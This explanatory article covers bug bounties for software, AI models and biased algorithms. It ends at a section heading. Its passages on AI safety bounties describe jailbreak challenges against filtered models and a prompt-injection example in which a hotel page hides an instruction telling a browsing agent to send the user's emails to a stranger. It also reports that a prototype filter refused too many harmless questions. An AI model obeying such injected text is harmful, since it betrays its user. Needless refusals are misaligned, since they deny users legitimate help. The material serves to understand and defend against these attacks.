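# Bug bounties: paying outsiders to find flaws in software, AI models and biased algorithms

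## How a software bug bounty works and where it came from

A bug bounty is an offer to pay people outside an organisation for valid reports of flaws in its systems. Most bounties concern software, and the flaws are mainly vulnerabilities, which let someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's messages or running their own code on a company's server. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta run their own programs. Google paid about $17 million to 747 researchers in 2025. Many smaller firms hire a bounty platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, to run their programs for them.

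Bounty hunters pick their own targets, work as long as they like, and earn nothing if they find no flaws. By contrast, a firm that hires penetration testers, specialists who attack a system under contract, pays for their time whether or not they find anything. Some organisations invite reports without offering money, an arrangement known as a vulnerability disclosure program.

### One report from start to finish

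A bug bounty page sets out the program's scope, which is the list of systems and kinds of flaw for which it will accept reports and pay. For example, a company that runs a website where patients book dental appointments and pay their bills might include the website and its phone app, but exclude the staff email system, attacks that flood the servers with traffic, and any attempt to trick employees. Scopes can be much broader. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, any security bug in the Chrome browser may qualify, subject to some conditions about which releases it affects.

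A researcher, Ana, creates two patient accounts for herself. She opens an invoice in the first account and notices that its web address ends in a number. When she replaces that number with the number of an invoice from her second account, the site displays the second invoice. The server checked that she was logged in, but not that the invoice belonged to the account she was using. Anyone with an account could presumably try one number after another and collect every patient's bills. Ana stops there, because her two accounts are enough to prove the flaw and she should not read strangers' records.

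Her report gives the web address, the exact requests she sent, screenshots, and a few lines on what a thief could do with the flaw. The company then triages the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. An engineer makes two fresh accounts, follows Ana's steps, gets the same result, and finds nothing like it in the company's records. Many reports don't get past triage. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used Google's own data on its programs and found that most reports never produce a bug for a product team to work on.

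The engineer now has to decide the flaw's severity, a grade for the damage it could do, which usually sets the payment. Many programs use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a formula that turns factors such as ease of attack and likely harm into a score from 0 to 10. Ana's flaw exposes private records, but an attacker needs an account and cannot change anything. It scores 6.5, near the top of the medium band. Ana argues for "high" because the invoices list treatments. The grade affects how much she earns. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, looked at 3,000 reports on HackerOne and found an average payment of $786 for a medium flaw, $2,610 for a high one and $7,924 for a critical one. The company keeps the medium grade and pays her $900. Google's reviewers have similar discretion. The company's public tables list maximum rewards, and the reviewers add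 bonuses or penalties for factors such as report quality.

The developers add the missing check, and Ana confirms that her trick no longer works. She would like to write about it. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the owner about a flaw first and publishes after an agreed time, here ninety days. The delay lets the company repair the site before thieves can read about the flaw, and the deadline gives it a reason to act on the report. Some programs pay only researchers who agree to stay silent, which critics regard as a way of hiding bad news.

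### Duplicates and safe harbour

Two days after Ana, a second researcher reports the same flaw and gets nothing, because the company already knows about it. Paying every finder would also let friends share one discovery and each collect a reward. Still, the rule is hard on researchers who find the same flaw independently but later. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) gives a duplicate rate of 30 to 40% and describes researchers who may spend weeks on a bug only for someone else to report it first.

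It isn't always obvious whether two reports describe the same flaw. Suppose the latecomer had found that the prescriptions page leaked records too. If the same faulty code serves both pages, one repair fixes both, and the company could fairly call his report a duplicate. Wang and colleagues explain that Google's reviewers treat bugs as duplicates when they trace them to the same underlying problem.

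Ana also needs legal protection from the company she is helping. She altered a request to make the company's server return a record, and computer-crime laws can cover that. Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its program's rules.

The researcher Kevin Finisterre has run into trouble both without such a promise and with a vague one. In 2002 he and a colleague at the security group SnoSoft told HP about 22 vulnerabilities in one of its operating systems, hoping to get a contract. According to PCWorld's *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce*, HP accused the group of breaking US copyright law after someone connected with it posted working attack code. Fifteen years later Finisterre found that the drone maker DJI had exposed the keys to cloud storage holding customers' data, including images of their passports. DJI had a bounty program and agreed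 that the find could earn $30,000. But the offer came with a nondisclosure agreement, and Finisterre said the company had also raised the possibility that his access broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. He turned down the money, as Communications of the ACM's *Bounties Mount for Bugs* recounts.

A company's promise binds only that company, so prosecutors could still charge researchers who relied on it. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice reduced that risk by saying federal prosecutors would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress has not written this policy into law, though, and it does not affect prosecutions under state law.

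### From a free car to the Pentagon

Histories of bug bounties usually start with an advertisement from Hunter & Ready, a Silicon Valley startup that offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, VRTX. The Computer History Museum records the text of a poster that reads "Get a bug if you find a bug." Some accounts date the offer to 1981, but Communications of the ACM, which reproduces part of the advertisement, gives 1983. The advertisement was a boast about quality and had little to do with security. Its closing line assured customers that there was no bug in their operating system. Still, the company publicly offered a prize to any stranger who could show that its product was defective.

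Netscape, maker of the leading web browser of its day, turned the idea into a program with rules. On October 10, 1995, it announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test versions of Navigator 2.0. *netscape rewards bug finders* (Bowers, 1995) reported that a spokeswoman told the Newsbytes news service it was, as far as the company could tell, the first contest of its kind. Netscape offered $1,000 for a severe security bug and an item from its shop for a lesser one. People who found other severe bugs were entered in a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. To qualify, a bug had to be new, and Netscape had to be able to reproduce it. Netscape also decided which bugs counted as severe.

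Bounty rules therefore covered scope, duplicates, reproduction and severity from the start, with the software's owner as judge. Complaints began early too. In *Bugs Bounty* (1995), a pseudonymous writer on a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts quoted the rules at length, calculated that the mugs would cost Netscape about as much as one of its shares, and wondered why a company asking for help would not promise to answer its email.

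Few firms followed, and the next buyers were middlemen. From 2002 the security company iDefense paid researchers up to $400 for flaws in other companies' software, passed the reports to the makers, and gave its own customers early warning. The Zero Day Initiative started a similar business in 2005. Both schemes paid for flaws even when the software's maker would not. Pedram Amini, who worked on both, told Fisher (2021), in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, that three researchers in different parts of the world once sent in the same bug at around the same time. Such overlap gave makers a reason to pay for reports, because a criminal may well have found a flaw that honest people keep finding independently.

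Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004. This was awkward because the project relied on volunteers, who might reasonably ask why their own work went unpaid. Lucas Adamski, then Mozilla's director of security engineering, explained to Fisher that bugs already had an underground market, while nobody was offering to buy unsolicited features. Mozilla could not match the underground price, but it only asked to be told about the flaw, whereas a criminal buyer wants a working exploit and exclusive use of it. The program is still running, and Mozilla's *Firefox Bug Bounty Rewards* records more than $4 million in payments.

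Google started paying for flaws in Chromium, the open-source base of its Chrome browser, in 2010, and extended the offer to its websites later that year. Researchers could test a browser privately on their own computers, but testing a website meant attacking a live service that ran on its owner's machines and that other people were using. Facebook followed in 2011 with a minimum reward of $500 and no maximum, according to Cobalt's *The History of Bug Bounty Programs*, a timeline by a company that sells such services.

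HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, took over the administration of bug bounties. Michiel Prins, a HackerOne co-founder, told Communications of the ACM that running a program used to take "an immense amount of effort", because someone had to validate reports, route each one to the right team and track the response. Platforms also handle payment and arbitrate disputes. They introduced invite-only programs as well. Haddix (2016), writing as a Bugcrowd executive in *The Bug Bounty Model*, stated that most programs were invite-only.

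Microsoft resisted bug bounties for a long time. When iDefense offered a $10,000 bonus for flaws that Microsoft would rate critical, eWeek reported the company's disapproval in *Microsoft Frowns on iDefense Hacking Challenge*. In 2013, Katie Moussouris, a security researcher at Microsoft, set up the company's own program, with rewards of up to $100,000, two hundred times Mozilla's original payment.

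Moussouris also helped create Hack the Pentagon, the US federal government's first bounty program, which the Department of Defense ran through HackerOne in 2016. Participants, who had to pass vetting first, found 138 vulnerabilities. The department later adopted a disclosure policy that opened more of its systems to outside researchers. After the military had invited hackers in, it was harder for banks and hospitals to call the practice reckless.

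### What the early programs cost

The first careful evidence that bounties were worth the money came from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), which examined about three years of payments from the Chrome and Firefox browsers' bounty programs.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
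| Average per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories | 28% | 24% |
| Cost per day | $485 | $658 |

Outsiders had therefore supplied roughly a quarter of the flaws that each browser's makers patched and announced. The researchers assumed that a developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day, including overheads. At that rate, each program cost about as much as one extra employee. One employee would probably have found fewer flaws. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases of Chrome, while its most prolific internal researcher found 263, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*.

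That is a good result for bounties, though the comparison favours them more than it seems to. A security engineer also repairs flaws and designs defences, which a bounty doesn't do. Employees also have to read the reports, and the total paid in rewards doesn't include their time. The hunters did less well, as most people who earned a reward in either program earned only one.

These figures date from a time when few firms paid bounties at all. Walshe and Simpson made a newer estimate from data on 212 HackerOne programs, collected in late 2018 and early 2019. The average program cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and could expect 156 valid reports a year, 13 of them critical. They estimated that a new software engineer in London cost about $65,000 in the first year, so a program cost more than one hire but less than two. Costs varied widely, with PayPal spending $3,766 a day. The comparison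 also depends on the employee chosen. At London salaries, the old Chrome and Firefox programs cost as much as three or four engineers instead of one.

Cost per flaw would matter less if staff could have found the same flaws anyway. Atefi and Sivagnanam (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied the same two browsers and found significant differences between the vulnerabilities that outside hunters, internal teams and real attackers discovered. The difference from internal teams is the better argument for a bounty, since it suggests that outsiders find flaws a new hire might not. The difference from attackers is a drawback, because some of the money goes on flaws that criminals were not using. The study recommends steering hunters towards the kinds of flaws that attackers are likely to exploit.

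### Uber's payment in 2016

A company can also misuse the word "bounty", as Uber did after intruders obtained the personal information of 57 million of its users in 2016. Uber paid $100,000 to have the data destroyed and did not tell the public that year. In February 2018 its chief information security officer, John Flynn, told a US Senate committee that Uber had verified the deletion before paying, and he expressed regret that it had kept quiet.

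Unlike the people Uber paid, Ana used her own accounts, took nobody's data and handed over the details before she knew what she would earn. If the company had refused to pay her, it could still have fixed the flaw. Uber's payment was a ransom, whatever it was called, because the recipients already held its users' records and might have published them if it refused. Even a proper reward does not release a company from telling people that a stranger has had their data. Uber later worked with HackerOne to rewrite its program's rules on what counts as good-faith research.

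### Four conditions that software bugs usually meet

Paying for each flaw works because software bugs usually meet four conditions that the behaviour of AI models often does not. Each bug is separate from the others, so a program can pay for it once and recognise duplicates. Ana's was a single missing check. Anyone can reproduce the bug, as an engineer who had never met Ana did by following her steps and seeing the same invoice. The owner can fix the bug and then test that the fix works, so the program makes the product safer as well as revealing its flaws.

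The last condition is that someone can grade how serious the flaw is, because otherwise there is no basis for a price. Software barely meets this condition. Walshe and Simpson cite earlier research that found a weak correlation between a flaw's score and the bounty paid for it, and critical flaws in their own data earned between $200 and $200,000.

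## Bounties on AI models: deciding what counts as a flaw

In 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty that offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws in its software but nothing for bad behaviour by its models, which people could report through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the company's explanation that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

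A common example is a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model give answers its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. Suppose a researcher, Ben, finds a wording that gets a chatbot to write a convincing scam email, then changes a few words and it works again. It is unclear whether he has found one flaw or two. For software, Google's reviewers can settle this by checking whether both reports trace back to the same faulty code. But no single line of code produces the chatbot's answers, which come from billions of numbers that the developer set through training. The developer can train the model to refuse Ben's wording, but it cannot test every other wording that might work. So jailbreaks don't clearly meet two of the four conditions that software bugs usually meet, being separate and being fixable.

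Jailbreaks are also hard to reproduce. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If Ben's prompt works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only refusals, and may close the report as false. An attacker who tries it 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. A bounty program therefore has to decide how often a jailbreak must work to earn a reward.

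Severity is no easier to judge. A rude poem and instructions for a nerve agent may both break a developer's rules, and an ordinary web search turns up plenty of forbidden material. OpenAI had described jailbreaks in general fairly well, but that still left room for a bounty on a few of the worst ones.

### A fixed list of forbidden questions

In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions. To qualify, a method had to get answers to a specified number of questions in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a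 chatbot's outputs. That slightly overstates the novelty, because Anthropic had already been paying invited researchers for safety flaws in its released models.

A fixed list of questions solves several of Ben's problems. Nobody has to decide whether his two wordings count as one flaw or two, because neither earns the reward unless it gets the model to answer every question on the list. An engineer can check a claim by running the method on each question. There is also little need to argue about severity, since Anthropic picked the questions for the harm their answers could do.

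Repairing a flaw is still difficult, but the safeguard Anthropic was testing made it easier than retraining Claude. The safeguard uses what Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and disallowed content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. When someone finds a way through, Anthropic can revise the list and retrain the filters.

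Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of the first trial. Participants received ten forbidden questions and had to find one method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running behind a prototype of the filters, to answer all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none of them succeeded.

The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, which makes the result less impressive. A filter that blocked every question about chemistry would pass the same test but be useless to a student with chemistry homework. The bounty could not expose excessive refusals because it paid only for harmful answers that got through. Anthropic found the problem separately and improved the system. In the company's own tests, the newer version raised the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by only 0.38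 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts.

### The public round of February 2025

Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded version of Claude online from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions by any means, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

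Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that a second was borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the final answer and rework the method for some other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, the $30,000 it had advertised plus $25,000 for the two participants who had won neither prize.

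All four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions, though the headline result is one universal jailbreak. Someone who wanted the information would care little whether it took one method or several. Whether a jailbreak is universal mainly affects how much work it will take to get the next question answered.

Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and passed it if the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that an improved grader would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes.

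Anthropic argues that the round was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but on a live service it could investigate suspicious users and update the filters. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could also keep trying for more than a week.

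### What no finds in 3,000 hours can show

The first trial's result sounds like proof of safety, and a short calculation shows how much it proves. Assume that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of *r* per hour of effort. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then e^(−3000*r*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

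e^(−3000*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.001

If universal jailbreaks occurred more often than once per 1,000 hours of work, the trial would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. The result therefore rules out a system that is jailbroken every 100 hours, but not one that is jailbroken every 1,500. One person working full time would need about six months to put in 1,000 hours, while the crowd in the public round took about two days.

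Even this limit depends on the constant rate, which is a poor assumption because participants differ enormously in skill. Suppose instead that some people can break the system and the rest never will, however long they try. None of the 183 participants succeeded, so the same kind of calculation puts the upper limit at about one capable person in 60. More hours from the same 183 people would barely change that figure.

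People also learn as they go. All four full passes in the public round came in the last two of its seven days. If effort and the success rate had been constant, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. The prize money may have drawn in more effort after the third day, which would make the pattern less surprising. If the round had closed after five days, there would have been no full passes to report.

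Another problem is that hours spent attacking one version of a system are weak evidence about the next. Anthropic has since built a second generation of the filters, which refused only 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. Red-teamers, people who attack a system with permission, spent more than 1,700 hours on it and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Those results alone give an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. This limit is looser than the prototype's only because the testing was shorter. The two sets of hours shouldn't be added together to get a tighter limit, because they tested different systems.

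### From contests to continuing programs

Both companies have moved towards bounties that stay open. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of filters it had not yet released. That round closed within days, and on 22 May the company moved its participants into an ongoing invite-only program covering a new model, Claude Opus 4. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Anthropic's maximum reward as $35,000. Participants must still apply or be invited, and their jailbreak must get answers to a preset list of harmful biology questions.

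OpenAI adopted the same design in 2025, two years after excluding model safety from its first program. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions on biological and chemical dangers with a single prompt in a fresh chat. The first team to do it with several prompts could earn $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the list to five questions and required that the prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing private program and raised the reward to $50,000.

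An open-ended program at least lets testing hours build up on whichever model is current, but comparing rounds is harder. Five questions are presumably easier to get through than ten, while the moderation rule makes winning harder, so a win in 2026 would not mean the same as a win in 2025. A prize for only the first success gives later finders less reason to come forward, so it can reveal that a universal jailbreak exists but not how many there are.

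### Paying for attacks on agents

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which mostly covers agents. These are AI systems that browse the web, send messages or run programs for a user. The program's main target is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI system reads make it act against its user. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page might contain an invisible instruction to send the traveller's emails to a stranger.

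This is much closer to an ordinary vulnerability than Ben's scam email. The victim is someone other than the attacker, and an engineer can check whether the emails left the account. The developer can also limit the damage without fixing the model, such as by requiring approval before the agent sends anything.

Ordinary jailbreaks remain outside the program. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat facts that are easy to find with a search engine. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that addresses the objection raised in 2023.

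OpenAI also requires that an attack work at least half the time. This makes reports easier for engineers to reproduce, but how often an attack works is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. An attacker whose hidden text reaches 1,000 agents and works on a tenth of them still has 100 victims. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes program rules under which OpenAI will accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke, so OpenAI may not always apply the threshold in practice.

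The same post counted only six rewarded reports, with a recent average payment of $250, which is the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the program or that OpenAI counts too little as valid. Six reports are too few to show which explanation is right. Low pay may also discourage reports. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, gave the maximum as $7,500, and OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

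Google makes a similar distinction. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that make its AI products take harmful actions or leak private data, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content. Its reasons, quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), are that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

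### What other AI companies accept

Most AI companies have not defined what counts as a flaw in an AI model. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. They then counted how often the policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
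|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern is clear enough. Companies readily accept a flaw that breaks a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer out of another's files. They are much less willing to accept complaints about what the model wrote. Eight vendors justified exclusions by saying the flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five cited poor reproducibility. Only two gave OpenAI's original reason, that they could not fix the problem directly.

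By contrast, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of 320 publicly recorded incidents of harm involving companies in the sample. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on press reports, so it probably over-represents failures that make good stories. Even so, the companies' policies offer little to someone who finds the kind of failure the public hears about most.

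A company may accept a report of an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. A researcher could not have known in advance that the company would act on such a report.

Finding out where to report a flaw can be difficult even at companies that have a reporting channel. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to a particular flaw. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its bounty program, so a finder has to classify the attack before knowing where to send it. The reporting forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. A jailbreak that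 works on several companies' models is even harder to report, because the finder has to report it to each company separately.

*FLARE-AI* proposes a single form for sending one report to several organisations. It defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition works for collecting reports, but a bounty needs a narrower one because a company cannot easily set a reward for breaches of an unwritten policy.

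### Checking a model against its documentation

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, tried writing the policy down first. In August 2024 it offered its language model OLMo as the target of a two-day bounty at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), a flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so hackers had to show a mismatch between OLMo and its documentation. The organisers deliberately made lofty claims about the model to give hackers more to challenge. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

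Most of the hackers approached the model as they would have approached software, submitting a single prompt that produced something harmful. The judges usually sent these submissions back, because everyone already knew that a language model sometimes fails. They wanted evidence that the model failed systematically, across many prompts of a certain kind. The system logged every prompt and response, so hackers could not submit only the failures and hide the prompts the model had handled well.

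During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for a systematic failure. Hackers then submitted many jailbreaks, since they could mass-produce them and earn $50 for each, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for them at that rate. One security engineer was annoyed by each rejection but kept going, learned to build a proper case, and left with $2,350. *To Err is AI* credits the early $50 payments with keeping him there.

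Sorting through these reports also led the judges to an ordinary, discrete bug that could be fixed directly. OLMo had a companion filter, WildGuard, which was supposed to stop harmful exchanges. The organisers had connected it so that it prompted OLMo to try again with instructions to refuse, when it should have inserted a refusal itself.

Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation seemed to support using OLMo for legal advice. He showed that the model gave such advice freely and sometimes made it up. This was serious because lawyers had already filed court papers containing cases that other chatbots had invented. In response, the judges changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. That removed the flaw under the contest's definition, although OLMo would presumably still have given the same advice.

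The definition also favours a developer that promises very little, since a model cannot fall short of a purpose that was never stated. A developer can avoid some of these arguments by listing the uses it permits and treating everything else as unsupported. Developers of general-purpose models tend instead to advertise them for almost anything and rule out particular uses after something goes wrong. McGregor and colleagues think combining the two approaches is probably best.

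## Bias bounties: scoring unfair treatment

A bias bounty pays people for showing that an algorithm treats groups of people unfairly. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) traces the idea to two 2018 articles, by JB Rubinovitz and by Amit Elazari Bar On, a legal researcher at Berkeley. People who tested websites for bias faced a legal problem much like the bug hunters'. *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty* (Elazari, 2018), a set of slides, quoted Facebook's terms of service, which banned automated data collection and false personal information. Checking whether the site showed men and women different job adverts would probably require both.

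In a 2020 report on how AI developers could earn trust, Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors recommended bounties for bias and safety flaws. They recognised that organisers would struggle to match payments to severity and that some biases would have no immediate fix, but suggested that a bounty could still pay for useful information. Several of them returned to the idea in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), which added that bounties don't relieve developers of the duty to look for bias before release.

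Of the four conditions that software bugs usually meet, severity and repair are the hardest for bias to meet. Kyra Yee, then a research engineer at Twitter, said in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that in security "you can either hack into something or you can't", whereas people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair. Repair may mean collecting new training data or scrapping the model. Sometimes there is no correct answer. If a photo of two people is too wide for a phone screen, any crop that fills the screen may have to leave one of them out.

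### The complaints about Twitter's cropping

Twitter had this problem. Its software cropped photos around the point that a model scored as most salient, meaning most likely to draw a viewer's eye. The model had learned from records of where people looked in pictures. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Thousands of people joined in, and many ran their own tests.

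A few examples can't establish a pattern, so Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran a larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They joined photos of celebrities from two groups side by side and recorded which person the model picked, repeating this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A model with no preference would pick each group half the time, but this one picked white women over Black men 63.5% of the time. Overall, it strongly favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people.

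But the preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored each photo separately and then compared the scores. They suspected that contrast contributed, since most of the photos had dark backgrounds, but they could not confirm it. Anyone filing this as a bug report would have to explain why one reasonable test showed a bias against Black men and another showed the opposite.

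Users had also complained that the software cropped photos to women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos per gender, Yee and colleagues found at most three crops that missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. They still recommended dropping the model, partly because it took away people's choice about how to present themselves, a harm that comparing percentages would not measure. In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard photos uncropped on phones.

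### The contest of 2021

Twitter (2021) then invited anyone with a HackerOne account to find harms that its own study had missed. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August. Entrants got the model and the cropping code, and had to submit a written case, code to reproduce their result, and an estimate of their own score.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, said in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* that the scoring rubric was the hardest part, because her team found very little research that itemized harms and put a value on each. The rubric gave base points for each type of harm, with more for stereotyping or under-representation than for damage to someone's reputation. Harms that arose from ordinary photos scored higher than those that needed a doctored image. Multipliers adjusted the points for the damage done, the number of users affected, the likelihood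 of the harm, and the quality of the evidence.

The team had eight entries on the last evening and about 32 the next morning, with less than 48 hours to grade them all. The four judges sometimes disagreed, and some staff were passionate about entries that weren't going to win. Twitter added honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low. The prizes totalled $7,000.

| Prize | Winner | Finding |
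|---|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student | The model preferred slim, young, feminine faces with light or warm skin |
| Second, $1,000 | HALT AI, a company | It rarely picked people with white hair or in wheelchairs |
| Third, $500 | Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher | It preferred Latin script to Arabic in memes |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer | It preferred emoji with lighter skin |
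| Most generalisable, $1,000 | An anonymous entrant | Padding around an image could get round the cropping |

Kulynych used StyleGAN2, a program that generates realistic faces, to make versions of faces that varied in features such as skin tone, slimness and femininity. He then ran the versions through Twitter's model and compared their scores. Lighting, pose and background stay mostly the same across versions of one generated face, so it is easier to tell what the model is responding to than with photos of two real people, which differ in those ways too.

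Kulynych reports in the interview *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* that the model favoured lighter or warmer skin in 37% of cases, more feminine features in about a quarter, and a younger or a slimmer face in 18% each. These results are for generated faces and don't show how often Twitter cropped out real people. Kulynych admitted in The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) that a week was too short for rigour. He thought the short deadline was a good thing, because a bounty could flag a harm early instead of leaving the software in use for years while someone gathered proof. That makes sense for a warning, though a company would want firmer evidence before it rebuilt a product.

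### What a harm to a small group is worth

Sasha Costanza-Chock, research director at the advocacy organisation Algorithmic Justice League, objected to the extra points for harms that affect more people. Small groups often suffer the worst harms from algorithms, and Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the scoring would discourage researchers from looking for bias against trans people.

Some of the rubric's weights survive in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő's entry on how the model treated photos of rich and poor homes. Verő claimed 20 base points for under-representation and used multipliers of 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for affecting all users, 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity. She then multiplied the base points by the sum of the multipliers.

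Suppose two entrants each prove one case of under-representation with equally good evidence, one affecting all users and the other a small group. Verő's entry doesn't give the multiplier for a small group, so assume it is 1.0:

Large group: 20 × (1.2 + **1.3** + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 126

Small group: 20 × (1.2 + **1.0** + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 120

The large group's score is 5% higher. If judges decided that a harm to fewer people was less likely to occur on a given day, and cut that multiplier to 1.0 too, the small group's score would drop to 114. Multiplying the factors instead of adding them would widen the 5% gap to 30%.

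By Verő's arithmetic, the penalty matters, but better evidence can outweigh it. The rubric also gave extra credit for harms that cut across several identities, which Costanza-Chock praised. The finding about wheelchairs took second place, but Twitter never published the winners' scores, so outsiders can't check how much the head count mattered.

*Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) examined who writes the rubric through a workshop on queer people's experience of AI. Two co-authors, Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, had worked on Twitter's contest. Participants extended existing lists of AI harms, or picked an AI system and worked out how it could hurt queer people. They worried that companies would overlook a minority's complaints, and that taking part in a bounty could expose people to hateful material or force them to come out.

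The researchers concluded that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. One workshop is weak evidence for such a strong claim, and the researchers acknowledge that its participants were comfortable being seen around LGBTQIA+ spaces. A community could certainly write a better rubric for the harms it experiences, and running the contest itself would remove the company's conflict of interest as judge. But the community would still need the company to provide access to the model and to change it.

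### A contest about a model on its way out

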